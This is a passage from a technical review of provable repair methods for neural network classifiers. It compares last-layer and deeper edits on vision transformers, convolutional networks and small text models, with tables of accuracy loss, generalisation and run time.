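| 4 classes, 2,000 images | Linear program | 0.01 | 43.8 | 440 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 0.22 | 53.4 | 537 s |
| | Combined | 0.08 | 49.1 | 541 s |
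| 20 classes, 10,000 images | Linear program | 0.02 | 31.7 | 3,095 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 3.24 | 36.2 | 3,960 s |
| | Combined | 0.74 | 37.8 | 3,576 s |
| 400 classes, 2,000 images | Linear program | 0.12 | 5.4 | 151,557 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 5.71 | 11.5 | 53 s |
| | Combined | 5.30 | 11.4 | 111,958 s |

With four classes, fine-tuning gains almost ten points more generalisation than the linear program and loses only 0.2 points of ordinary accuracy. With 20 classes, this loss, called drawdown, grows to 3.24 points, or 1,620 test images, and the combined variant beats fine-tuning on both generalisation and drawdown. DeiT shows the same pattern, with a drawdown of 4.33 points for fine-tuning and 0.62 for the combined variant.

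The choice between the combined variant and the plain linear program depends on which images the system will process. In the 20-class case, the combined variant loses 0.72 points on ordinary images and gains 6.1 on corrupted images of the repaired classes, so it has the higher overall score if such corrupted images make up more than about 11% of the total. In the four-class case, the threshold is just over 1%.

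With 400 classes, the combined variant improves little on fine-tuning. It takes 31 hours and has a drawdown of 5.30 points, while fine-tuning takes 53 seconds and has a drawdown of 5.71. Fine-tuning was so fast that it probably needed very few iterations, so the single iteration in the combined variant may already have caused most of the drawdown. That leaves a choice between fine-tuning and the remaining method, which takes 42 hours but has a drawdown of 0.12 points.

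On the models cut to 50 classes, the linear program generalised better than fine-tuning in all six repairs with 12 or more classes. In the largest such repair of ViT-L/32, the linear program gained 8.0 points and fine-tuning gained 4.0. These repair sets had no rotated images, so fine-tuning's advantage in the main experiments may come partly from learning to cope with rotation.

The run time of fine-tuning is also less predictable. On DeiT, fine-tuning took 2,282 seconds for 2,000 images and 1,950 seconds for 4,000, while the linear program's time grew steadily from 386 to 820 seconds.

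On the full 1,000-class models with up to 20 classes in the repair set, the combined variant always generalised five to seven points better than the linear program alone. Some of the benefit of fine-tuning therefore remains after the solver step on vision transformers, contrary to what *WARP* reports for text transformers.

### Results since 2024

No provable repair from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover a larger vision model or use features from CLIP or DINOv2, two widely used families of pre-trained image models. The newer work with guarantees deals with smaller image models or text.

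Unlike last-layer repair methods, ProRepair (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*) changes the early layers and keeps the later ones fixed. It finds a box of feature vectors that the later layers classify correctly, then adjusts the early layers by gradient descent until the repair images' features fall inside the box.

The ProRepair experiments used networks with a backdoor, meaning that an attacker has trained the network to give a wrong label whenever a certain pattern appears in the image. The models were ResNet18 and two smaller VGG networks, on four datasets of small images, and each repair used 50 misclassified images. ProRepair succeeded in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and attack, taking at most 2.3 seconds for each. The average drawdown was under 2 points, and accuracy on other images with the attacker's pattern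 reached about 73%.

Ma and colleagues also ran the two older tools, APRNN and PRDNN, on the same tasks, a rare outside test of both. APRNN took between 142 and 1,748 seconds and found no repair in two of the 24 cases. PRDNN took up to 23,059 seconds and ran out of memory for ResNet18 on the dataset with 100 classes. Their drawdown varied widely. APRNN lost less than a point of accuracy in one ResNet18 case, but on a VGG network for traffic signs it cut ordinary accuracy from 97.6% to 5.4%, and PRDNN cut it to 8.4%.

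Ma and colleagues ran these tools as competitors in their own experiment, and a backdoored network is an unusually hard case because its features may reflect the attacker's pattern more than the object. Still, the results show that a classifier can be nearly useless even with a guarantee on 50 images. The comparison did not include PRoViT, so its low drawdown has not been checked in this way.

For text, *WARP* repairs 47 to 108 sentences at a time by editing the second-to-last layer. Every repair succeeded, but general accuracy fell from about 98% to 91–93% for the sentiment models, measured on Yelp reviews, and from 99% to 84–86% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Larger repair sets made the models more robust to new attacks but lowered general accuracy by 5 to 10 points. PRoViT's linear program lost far less general accuracy on repair sets of up to 10,000 images,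 all at least 20 times as large as *WARP*'s biggest. However, the two methods were tested on different tasks and edited different layers, so these results are weak evidence about which is better.

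## Experiments comparing layers and architectures: when the last layer is enough

Nawas and colleagues claim that editing only the last layer of a vision transformer does far less damage than editing every layer, and that last-layer repair does not work well on a convolutional network. Their experiments only partly support each claim.

### The same repair on four networks

The repair sets for ResNet152 and VGG19 were built in the same way as those for the transformers, with 2,000 to 10,000 images from 4 to 20 classes. Both networks end in a linear layer, so all three variants of PRoViT apply without changes. The table shows the lowest and highest drawdown across the five repair sets, in percentage points.

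| Network | Ordinary accuracy before | Repair-set accuracy before | Linear program | Fine-tuning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 | 77.0% | 16–21% | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.22 to 3.24 | 0.08 to 0.74 |
| DeiT | 81.7% | 17–24% | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.28 to 4.33 | −0.01 to 0.62 |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 7–9% | 1.03 to 1.86 | 38.5 to 58.6 | 40.5 to 47.7 |
| ResNet152 | 78.3% | 10–12% | 11.3 to 21.3 | 77.3 to 77.9 | 76.7 to 77.9 |

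The linear program found a repair in all 20 cases, so the last layer was enough for the guarantee on every network. On other images, ResNet152 lost up to 21.3 percentage points of accuracy, equivalent to more than 10,000 of the 50,000 test images. VGG19 lost at most 1.9 points, dozens of times more than the transformers lost but less than ViT-L/32 lost when fine-tuned on its largest repair set.

Nawas and colleagues describe the drawdown as extremely high for both convolutional networks. This is true of the two variants with fine-tuning, but with the linear program alone it is true only of ResNet152. An engineer might well accept the linear program's result on VGG19. Two networks of each kind are also too few to establish a rule about architectures.

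### What fine-tuning did to the convolutional networks

After fine-tuning on four classes, ResNet152 classified 0.39% of the ordinary test images correctly, or about 196 images. The test set has 50 images per class, so a network that assigns every image one of the four repaired labels can get at most 200 right. Fine-tuning almost certainly produced such a network. The fine-tuning loss covers only images from the repaired classes, so it does not rise if the network also scores those classes highest on all other images.

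This also makes the generalisation figures misleading. The generalisation set contains only images from the repaired classes, so a network that never gives any other label has a much easier task. This same fine-tuned ResNet152 has the highest generalisation in any of these experiments, at 56.6 points. A fairer test would add corrupted images from classes outside the repair set.

The combined variant reduced ResNet152's accuracy almost as much as full fine-tuning did. Its single iteration of fine-tuning was therefore enough to cause the drop, which suggests that the steps were too large for this network. A smaller learning rate might have given a different result.

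### Fine-tuning every layer of a transformer

The evidence against editing all layers comes from a baseline that fine-tunes the whole transformer until it classifies every repair image correctly. On ViT-L/32, repairing 2,000 images this way reduced accuracy from 77.0% to about 0.2%. Generalisation was 24.7 points, compared with 53.4 for fine-tuning the last layer alone. With 8,000 or more images, the baseline exceeded the 20,000-second time limit.

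These results reflect the training setup as much as the choice of layers. Fine-tuning all layers can leave the early ones almost unchanged, so it could also reach a good last-layer repair. The 0.2% accuracy is again consistent with a network that outputs only the repaired labels. Nawas and colleagues do not report a learning rate or a search over settings for this baseline, and the repair set included no images from other classes to keep the network accurate on them.

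Other experiments show how much these choices matter. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned all layers of a small digit classifier with two learning rates. On one repair set, the higher rate had not produced a repair after half an hour and had reduced ordinary accuracy by 85.2 points. The lower rate produced one in under a second and reduced accuracy by 4.7 points. *WARP* includes a baseline that fine-tunes every layer of a text transformer on the repair set together with 200 or 800 examples that should keep their labels. General accuracy fell by 5 to 18 points, a serious but not catastrophic loss.

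The baseline shows that unprotected fine-tuning of all layers can destroy a vision transformer. But showing that the last layer is the best one to edit would require comparing it with, for example, the last encoder block, using tuned settings and the same images.

### Possible reasons for the difference

Nawas and colleagues leave the theory to future work. Their four networks differ in several ways besides architecture, and most of these differences, taken alone, do not fit the results.

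The sign of the features could explain why fine-tuning failed on both convolutional networks, ResNet152 and VGG19. Each fine-tuning step adds multiples of the repair images' feature vectors to the weights. Suppose a step adds a · v to the weights of a repair image's correct class, where v is the image's feature vector and a is positive. On another image with feature vector u, the score of that class changes by a(v · u). The features of both networks come from ReLUs, so they are never negative, and neither is v · u. The class's score therefore rises on almost every photograph. A vision transformer normalises its features, which gives them both signs, so v · u can be close to zero for an unrelated image. The sign of the features does not explain why the linear program did so much better on VGG19 than on ResNet152.

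The number of features does not explain the differences in drawdown either. VGG19 has 4,096 features, twice as many as ResNet152 and four times as many as ViT-L/32, but ResNet152 had by far the highest drawdown. Starting accuracy also fails to explain the differences. VGG19 classified the fewest repair images correctly before the repair, so it had the most errors to correct, but its drawdown was much lower than ResNet152's.

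The training recipe may matter too. PyTorch trained its ViT-L/32 with a modified version of DeiT's recipe, whereas its original ResNet152 and VGG19 weights come from simpler recipes. These experiments therefore vary the recipe along with the architecture.

A few further repairs could separate these explanations:

- PyTorch also distributes ResNet152 weights from a newer recipe. Repairing both versions on the same images would change the recipe and keep the architecture.
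- Subtracting the average feature vector from all features, and adjusting the biases to compensate, leaves every prediction of ResNet152 unchanged but gives the features both signs. The linear program would then choose a different smallest edit.
- Refitting the last layer of ResNet152 on half of its features would test the effect of their number.
- Choosing repair sets on which all networks start with the same accuracy would remove that difference.
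- ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that normalises its features before the last layer, as transformers do. Low drawdown on ConvNeXt would count against an explanation based on convolutions.

These tests would be cheap. The four-class linear program for ResNet152 took 31 minutes, and most of the tests could reuse stored feature vectors.

### Earlier layers in smaller networks

Direct comparisons between layers exist only for small networks. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's SqueezeNet repairs, repairing the best of the ten layers never lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 5.3 points, while repairing the worst lowered it by 39 to 59 points, depending on the repair set. This loss, called drawdown, was much higher for some of the early layers and consistently low for the later ones, so they suggest starting with the later layers of ImageNet networks. Three layers gave no repair with all 752 photographs,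 and the solver proved that none exists for two of them. Repair speed is a poor guide to choosing a layer, because the layer with the fastest repair always lost at least 31 points.

The SqueezeNet results support repairing late layers in general more than repairing the last layer specifically, because SqueezeNet ends with a convolution and an averaging step and so has no linear map from a feature vector to class scores.

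Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a three-layer digit classifier on foggy digits by editing either the last layer or the one before it. Editing the last layer caused more drawdown, the loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. In their largest repair, it lowered that accuracy by 5.9 points and raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 46.0, while editing the layer before it gave a loss of 2.4 and a gain of 42.9. Smaller repair sets gave the same ordering. The last layer was much faster to repair, taking 18 seconds instead of 11 minutes. On an ACAS Xu aircraft network, however, only the last layer had a repair.

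*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) compared repairing the last layer with repairing the dense layer before it, on images of digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Some of the networks had a backdoor triggered by a white square in the corner of the image (poisoned). Others misclassified images with small changes designed to cause errors (adversarial). The table shows the change in accuracy after repair, in percentage points, on images with the square or the adversarial changes and on ordinary images.

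| Network and fault | Faulty images, last layer | Faulty images, layer before | Ordinary images, last layer | Ordinary images, layer before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, poisoned | +45.56 | +1.81 | −3.11 | −0.01 |
| Digits, adversarial | +10.40 | +3.87 | −3.14 | −4.15 |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned | +3.77 | +0.81 | −0.61 | +0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | +0.27 | +0.34 | −0.27 | −0.07 |

Repairing the last layer corrected more of the faulty images than repairing the intermediate layer before it in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the intermediate repair gained 1.80 points with another setting, reported in the paper's appendix, which is better than the table shows. When the aim was to raise overall accuracy rather than fix a specific fault, repairing either layer gained at most 0.2 points. Usman and colleagues conclude that neither layer is consistently better.

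However, their comparison varies the constraints and the number of editable weights as well as the layer. For the last layer, the solver had to give the correct class the highest score and could change only five weights per class. For the layer before, it had to reproduce a ReLU on/off pattern typical of correctly classified images and could change a tenth of the weights entering the suspect neurons. The method then merges separate repairs for each class, so the final network has no guarantee even on the repair images. With more images or more editable weights, the last-layer constraints often had no solution. This is weak evidence about a full last-layer repair, in which every weight can change.

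### The case for going one layer deeper

*WARP* gives the strongest argument against editing only the last layer. In its two-class text transformers, the last layer has only 1,538 parameters, while the dense layer before it has 589,824 weights.

Protected examples worsen this shortage. In the sentiment experiment with DistilBERT, *WARP* repaired 108 sentences and protected another 800. The total of 908 exceeds the 769 examples that a last layer with 768 features is guaranteed to fit, so a last-layer repair may not exist. Editing the preceding layer changes the feature vectors, so this limit does not apply.

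A nonlinear function follows the edited layer, so the method works by approximation:

1. A short round of fine-tuning on eight separate examples makes the class scores more sensitive to the layer, if necessary. This step can also change the last layer.
2. The method approximates the effect of a small weight change on each margin by a linear function.
3. It solves a quadratic program for the smallest change that gives the repair examples a margin of 1.0 and the protected ones a margin of 0.3, according to the approximation.
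4. It applies the change, runs the real network and repeats from step 2 until every repair example has the required margin.

The guarantee on the repair set comes from the check in step 4, which uses the real network. If the loop never reaches this check, the method produces no repair.

All four repairs succeeded, but they lowered general accuracy by 6 to 15 points. Accuracy on new adversarial sentences rose from 22–23% to 65–69% for sentiment, and from 37–39% to 44–48% for entailment (whether one sentence follows from another).

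These experiments do not show that the extra weights were necessary. To save computation, *WARP* restricts each change to two directions, so each quadratic program has 1,536 free variables, about as many as the whole two-class last layer has weights. Later rounds use new directions, which adds some freedom, but the method never adjusts most of the 589,824 weights independently. In the entailment experiments, the repair and protected sets together had at most 250 examples, well within what a last layer can normally fit. *WARP* does not include last-layer repair among its baselines, which would be the most direct test of its argument.

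### Why two classes may not predict a thousand

*WARP* also tested repairs without protected examples. General accuracy on the sentiment task then fell to about 1%, compared with about 50% for random guessing between two classes.

The likely reason applies only to two-class tasks. The model initially mislabels every repair example, so a repair that swaps the two labels on all inputs corrects those examples and breaks every example that was right. If this happened, accuracy on new adversarial sentences should become 100% minus its earlier value, and the results are close to that.

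| Task and model | Accuracy before solving | Prediction if labels swap | Accuracy without protected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 20.9% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 22.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |
| Entailment, DistilBERT | 37.7% | 62.3% | 56.5% |
| Entailment, BERT | 42.8% | 57.2% | 58.3% |

Protected examples prevent a complete swap. Adding more of them raises general accuracy on the sentiment task, to about 96% with 2,400 examples, but lowers accuracy on adversarial sentences. Some of the gain in the main results may therefore come from partly reversing the old decisions.

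In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a misclassified image could have any of 999 wrong labels, so no simple swap corrects every error. Changing the last layer can also move the boundary around "street sign" without moving the one between two breeds of dog, whereas a two-class model has only one boundary, which determines the label of every example. This may be why the transformers lost almost no accuracy when PRoViT's linear program repaired them, even though it protected no images from other classes.

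*WARP*'s method would also need changes for a vision transformer. In each round, it constrains the correct class only against the highest-scoring wrong class, and with 1,000 classes, another wrong class could overtake the correct one after the edit. ViT-B/16 also has no separate dense layer just before its last layer, so the nearest earlier weights are in the normalisation step and the last encoder block.

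### What frozen features contain

Research on spurious correlations gives independent evidence about frozen features. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and classifiers often rely on the background.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) froze the feature extractor and trained a new last layer on a small set of images in which each combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In a similar test with hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The features already contained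 the necessary information, but the old last layer had given it too little weight. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for such problems.

This kind of retraining guarantees nothing about any particular image, but it shows when a last-layer repair has useful features to work with and when it may not. In one artificial dataset, an easy digit and a harder picture of a car or truck each predicted the label perfectly during training. The network learned the digit but learned too little about the vehicle for a new last layer to recover high accuracy.

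The source of the images also matters. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group was 80.7% after retraining on images the extractor had been trained on, and 88.3% after retraining on new images. The features of training images are not typical of new ones, so a repair set should come from outside the training data. *NNrepair* drew its examples from the training set, which may be one reason for its small gains in overall accuracy.

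The evidence for retraining only the last layer is weaker for weather corruptions. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layers of two ImageNet models on ordinary photographs and copies with altered textures, then tested them on ImageNet-C. Accuracy rose from 39.8% to 40.7% for ResNet-50 and from 49.7% to 52.0% for ViT-B/16. Training every layer of ResNet-50 on the same mixture gave 45.7%, so retraining the last layer alone achieved only a small part of the possible gain. On ordinary images, the retrained ResNet-50 lost 1.5 points and the transformer gained 0.5. This matches the split that Nawas and colleagues found, but the transformer was also trained on a much larger dataset, so architecture is again not the only difference between the models.

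Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the best layers to tune depend on the kind of change in the images. For image corruptions, tuning only the first few layers worked best. This is consistent with the SqueezeNet results, because Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the damage to ordinary images, whereas Lee and colleagues aimed to adapt the network to new ones. An engineer who needs good accuracy on all foggy photographs may therefore need to edit early layers, even if a last-layer repair corrects every photograph in the repair set.

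Later studies also qualify the claim that retraining the last layer is enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining sometimes helps even with unbalanced data. They had expected larger margins to explain this, but the smallest margin predicted group accuracy poorly. Retraining helped when the groups were better balanced in the new data than in the training data, but not when the balance was the same.

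If the same holds for repair, the choice of images may matter more than the size of the required margin. PRoViT's repair sets contained only images from the repaired classes. Adding protected images from other classes would be a simple way to measure how much of ResNet152's drawdown comes from the network and how much from the repair set.

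## Experiments on regions: how far guarantees for infinitely many images have got

Experiments on region repair have used much smaller networks and images than experiments on pointwise repair. The table lists the main region repairs of image classifiers and two repairs of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance network. The "Dimensions" column gives the number of independent directions in which each region extends. Drawdown is in percentage points, and for ACAS Xu it is the share of previously safe situations that became unsafe.

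| Tool | Network | Regions | Dimensions | Extractor frozen | Time | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN (2021) | Digits, 3 layers | 100 lines from clear to foggy | 1 | Yes | 18 s | 5.9 |
| PRDNN (2021) | ACAS Xu | 10 planes | 2 | Yes | 21 s | 0 |
| APRNN (2023) | Digits, 9 layers | 5 polytopes of rotated digits | Up to 6 | No | 59 s | −0.07 |
| APRNN (2023) | ACAS Xu | 27,600 polytopes | 5 | No | 102 s | Not given |
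| APRNN (2023) | Digits, 3 layers | Box over 16 pixels | 16 | No | 13,193 s | Under 0.5 |
| PREPARED (2024) | CIFAR-10, 17.2 million parameters | 50 boxes over all pixels | 3,072 | Yes | 88 s | 4.0 |
| PREPARED (2024) | TinyImageNet, 51.9 million parameters | 50 boxes over all pixels | 12,288 | Yes | 663 s | 0.7 |

### Lines and planes

Each of PRDNN's 100 lines ran from a clear handwritten digit to a foggy copy of it. The lines gave 16,024 key points, which put about 144,000 constraints on class scores into the last-layer program. The program had 1,010 parameters to choose. Of the 18 seconds, finding the linear regions took one and the solver took 13.

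Repairing ten lines lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.7 points. Increasing the repair from ten lines to 100 lowered it by only another 0.2 points and raised generalisation to other foggy digits from 32.1 to 46.0 points.

A line through a large convolutional network would be much harder to handle. The digit network has 200 ReLUs and about 160 key points per line. PRDNN lists each boundary point twice, once for the piece on each side, so a line probably crosses about 80 linear pieces. If the number of pieces grows in proportion to the number of ReLUs, a network with a million ReLUs would have about 400,000 pieces per line. ResNet152 has about 800,000 ReLUs in its first layer alone. A single line could therefore produce a larger linear program than the 10,000 images in the largest pointwise repair, unless most of its key points were redundant.

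The ACAS Xu repair covered ten two-dimensional slices of a five-dimensional input space, with more than 150,000 key points. None of the 5,466 safe test situations became unsafe, and 5,176 of 5,466 unsafe ones outside the slices became safe. The improvement outside the slices matters more in practice than the guarantee, because the slices have no thickness in five dimensions and a real encounter between aircraft would almost never fall exactly on one.

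### Polytopes with listed corners

APRNN can cover regions with more dimensions, but its region repairs also change earlier layers, so they are not last-layer repairs.

In one experiment, Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8 and rotated each by −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 10. The seven copies of each image formed the corners of a polytope, and the repaired network had to label every blend of them "8". The repair took 59 seconds and slightly improved accuracy on clear digits. Because all five regions share one label, raising the bias for "8" far enough would also have met the specification, so the achievement is meeting it without losing accuracy on clear digits.

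They then tested the same five digits at every whole degree of rotation. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 99.3%. A blend of a digit at 20 degrees and the same digit at 30 degrees looks like a double exposure, not like the digit at 25 degrees, so the remaining errors must be rotated images outside the polytope.

PRDNN could not handle these polytopes directly, so Tao and colleagues gave it triangles between the corners, which produced 12,394 vertices. That repair took 3,834 seconds, and the repaired network still made errors inside the polytopes.

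The strongest region guarantee in the table is for ACAS Xu. Five safety rules apply to the network, and Tao and colleagues divided the whole valid input space for them into 27,600 polytopes with six corners each. The repair took 102 seconds and produced a network that provably obeys all five rules throughout that space. They do not report how often its advice otherwise differs from the original network's. In a smaller repair of 24 boxes, 0.60% of about 284 million previously safe points became unsafe.

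Dividing up the whole space works because there are only five inputs. For images, Tao and colleagues measured how many of the 784 pixels in a foggy MNIST digit could vary independently by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 16 pixels, the possible variations form a box with 65,536 corners, and the repair took 13,193 seconds on average. Each further pixel doubles the number of corners, and if the time only doubled as well, a repair over 30 pixels would take nearly seven years.

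### Boxes around whole images

PREPARED can let every pixel vary because it does not list corners. Tao and Thakur tested it on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. For each dataset, they took 50 foggy images that the network misclassified and required the repaired network to correctly label every image whose pixel values all lie within 0.5/255 (CIFAR-10) or 1/255 (TinyImageNet) of the original's.

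They tried editing up to the last five layers, but the results they report come from editing only the last layer. They used the verification tool DeepPoly to bound the frozen features. These are the largest last-layer region repairs published.

The table compares PREPARED with four other methods. "Proved" is the number of regions, out of 50, where a verifier could confirm the right label for every image in the region. Accuracy loss is in percentage points. DL2, SABR and STAPS are training methods, which Tao and Thakur ran with a verifier in the loop until the verifier confirmed every region or time ran out.

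| Method | CIFAR-10: proved | Accuracy loss | Time | TinyImageNet: proved | Accuracy loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | 50 | 3.99 | 88 s | 50 | 0.69 | 663 s |
| APRNN | 5 | 0.28 | 20 s | 12 | 0.10 | 417 s |
| DL2 | 50 | 5.65 | 4,780 s | 47 | 6.02 | 14,400 s |
| SABR | 50 | 22.14 | 38 s | 50 | 8.61 | 230 s |
| STAPS | 50 | 21.86 | 15 s | 50 | 8.01 | 112 s |

The APRNN row shows that a pointwise repair may guarantee little about the region around an image. APRNN also edited only the last layer, apparently to correct just the 50 images, and 45 of the 50 CIFAR-10 regions still lacked a proof afterwards. This is probably because the smallest edit that corrects the images leaves them close to the decision boundary.

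PREPARED kept the most accuracy of the methods that proved all 50 regions, but it made other images less robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a verifier can prove robust at the given distance. It fell from 20.46% to 16.80% on TinyImageNet, a relative drop of about 18%, and from 75.77% to 71.45% on CIFAR-10.

The distances are also very small. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the CIFAR-10 regions extend no more than half a step from the original in any value. Each region therefore contains infinitely many points, but the original is the only one that such a file can hold. The guarantee is still useful against rounding and other small numerical differences in image preparation. In the TinyImageNet regions, each of the 12,288 values can go up one step, down one step or stay the same, which gives far too many images to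 check one by one.

Neither distance covers a change in fog thickness, which shifts many pixels by much more than one step. On the same 50 images at the four other fog levels, the repaired networks classified 189 of 200 correctly for CIFAR-10 and 149 of 200 for TinyImageNet, but the guarantees do not extend to these foggier or clearer versions.

Both networks were also unusually easy to bound because they were trained with SABR, a form of certified training that adjusts the weights to keep a verifier's bounds tight. Such training lowers accuracy, and the TinyImageNet network classified only 28.85% of test images correctly before the repair. Repairing this network, which has 51.9 million parameters, therefore does not show that PREPARED could repair an ordinary network of that size.

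### A transformer and a physics model

Tao and Thakur also edited the last layer of a 12-layer BERT model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. Each region is a small box around the numbers that represent a sentence. DeepT, the verification tool that bounded the features, could not handle every sentence, so they used only the 66 it could handle at a distance of 0.0001 and the 26 it could handle at 0.0005.

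PREPARED secured all the sentences in both sets. The set of 66 took 981 seconds and lowered accuracy from 84.07% to 83.52%, and the set of 26 took 326 seconds and lowered it to 82.42%. However, most of the sentences did not need repair, because DeepT had already certified 60 of the 66 and either 24 or 25 of the 26 (the paper gives both numbers). The experiment shows that last-layer region repair can work on a transformer, but the sentences tested were chosen because the tool could bound them.

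Another experiment defined the region by data instead of a fixed distance. The network models the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle on a 31-by-31 grid, and conservation of mass is a linear condition on its output. PREPARED edited the last three layers so that the condition holds on the convex hull of all the training points. The remaining violation was about 10⁻¹², the same as in the reference data, compared with 10⁻⁵ for ordinary training. The relative error on test data rose from 0.26% to 0.50%.

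### The verification benchmarks

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. Each benchmark pairs networks with properties to prove or refute, and they selected every case in which a network violated a property. PREPARED edited the network to satisfy that one property in all 423 cases, taking at most 45 seconds for each. With a limit of ten minutes, DL2 with a verifier in the loop succeeded in 185 cases and APRNN with a verifier succeeded in 117.

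About half of these cases (211) involve image classifiers. For them, success on a single property is weak evidence, because a specification with only one label always has a last-layer repair. The competition also provides no test data, so Tao and Thakur could not measure drawdown, and some of the 423 edited networks may be of little use beyond satisfying the repaired property.

A harder version of the test required each network to satisfy all of its properties at once, including those it already satisfied. PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases, including all 15 with image classifiers, while APRNN succeeded in 48 and DL2 in 45. The edited layers ranged from only the last one to the last eight, depending on the benchmark, so these totals do not measure last-layer repair on its own.

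### ProGrad: ImageNet models, but finite lists

In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tao and Thakur applied ProGrad to ResNet50 and ResNet152 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ProGrad edits a classifier's last layer and provides guarantees about its derivatives instead of its labels.

They used it to control Grad-CAM, a heat map that shows which parts of an image raised the score of a given class. The map is a weighted sum of the network's last feature maps, and the coefficients are average derivatives of the class score. When the feature extractor is frozen, these coefficients are linear in the last layer's weights, so a linear program can constrain the map to a chosen shape.

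The edit set consisted of slightly noisy images that the network misclassified, although it classified the clean versions correctly. ProGrad had to make each noisy image's heat map match the clean image's map at every position, to within 0.01 for 100 images or 0.05 for 1,000.

| Network | Images | Time | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 100 | 22 min | 78.31% | 78.08% |
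| ResNet152 | 1,000 | 3 h 51 min | 78.31% | 77.43% |
| ResNet50 | 100 | 25 min | 76.13% | 75.38% |
| ResNet50 | 1,000 | 3 h 37 min | 76.13% | 74.33% |

ProGrad met every constraint, but the guarantee covers only the listed images. Tao and Thakur list extending it to polytopes as future work. A derivative describes behavior near an image, and in a ReLU network it is constant throughout the image's linear region, but that region may be extremely small, and the heat map also depends on the features, which change within it. The share of heat-map positions within a looser tolerance of 0.1 rose only from 33% to 42% on 4,000 versions of the same images with other noise levels.

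The constraints also do not require the right label, so a noisy image can have the right heat map and still be misclassified.

The accuracy figures bear on the earlier question of whether ResNet152 suits last-layer repair. PRoViT's linear program lowered that network's accuracy by 11 to 21 points, while ProGrad lowered it by 0.88 points when it edited the same layer for 1,000 images. The tasks differ in their constraints and in the severity of the corruption, but ProGrad's result shows that ResNet152's last layer can be edited for many images without a large loss of accuracy.

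### Solvers during training, and added patches

DeepSaDe is a slower way to get guarantees over regions. According to Tao and Thakur, this training method sets only the last layer with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. Such a solver can handle an "or" in the specification directly, but training can take 500 times as long as ordinary training with a penalty for violations, even though the solver sets only one layer.

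*ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original network unchanged and adds small networks called patches. An indicator checks whether an input lies in a box around one of the repaired images. If it does, the matching patch adds its output to the class scores. Training continues until DeepPoly's bounds prove that every input in the box gets the right label.

On MNIST, this corrected all 1,000 given adversarial images for a small fully connected network at a distance of 0.05, taking 757 seconds and causing no drawdown. At a distance of 0.3, it corrected between 94% and 99.6% of them on the same network, so the repair cannot have been proven for every box.

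For large networks, Chi and colleagues use sampling instead of sound bounds, which took too much memory and time and became too loose over many layers. They draw random images from each region, record their feature vectors and train the patch on the smallest box that contains those vectors. Other images in the same region may have features outside that box, and they state that the result has no provable guarantee.

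### Can anyone bound the features of a large extractor?

PRoViT's repairs of ViT-L/32 suggest that the last-layer program would scale to a large model. It is still unclear whether a verification tool can bound the features tightly enough for the program to have a useful solution.

The box condition gives a rough idea of how tight the bounds must be. Let every feature vary by up to r around a vector m, and let c be the difference between the weight vectors of two classes. Ignoring the biases, the correct class stays ahead as long as

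r < (c · m) / (|c_1| + … + |c_p|)

If the entries of c are all about the same size, the right-hand side equals the typical size of a feature times the cosine similarity between c and m. With a cosine similarity of 0.2, for example, the bounds must determine each feature to within 20% of its typical size.

Simple box bounds lose precision within a few layers. Suppose a layer has 768 inputs, as in ViT-B/16, and its weights have random signs and equal size 1/√768, which keeps the outputs about as large as the inputs. If every input can vary by r, an output can vary by up to 768 · r/√768, or about 28r. If r starts at one step of an 8-bit pixel (0.004), the bound grows to 0.11 after one such layer and 3.0 after two, while a typical value is about 1. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, each with several such layers.

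Reported results on large networks are consistent with this, although real weights are not random and linear relaxations are tighter than boxes. Tao and Thakur left the VGG16 benchmark out of their tests because computing the bounds on its inner layers exhausted both main memory (384 GB) and graphics memory (48 GB). VGG16 is slightly smaller than the related VGG19, on which APRNN had repaired 50 individual images using the same amount of memory. Among transformers, the nearest comparison to ViT-B/16 is the 12-layer BERT model, for which DeepT could handle only some sentences at very small distances. DeepT dates from 2021, and newer verifiers may do better.

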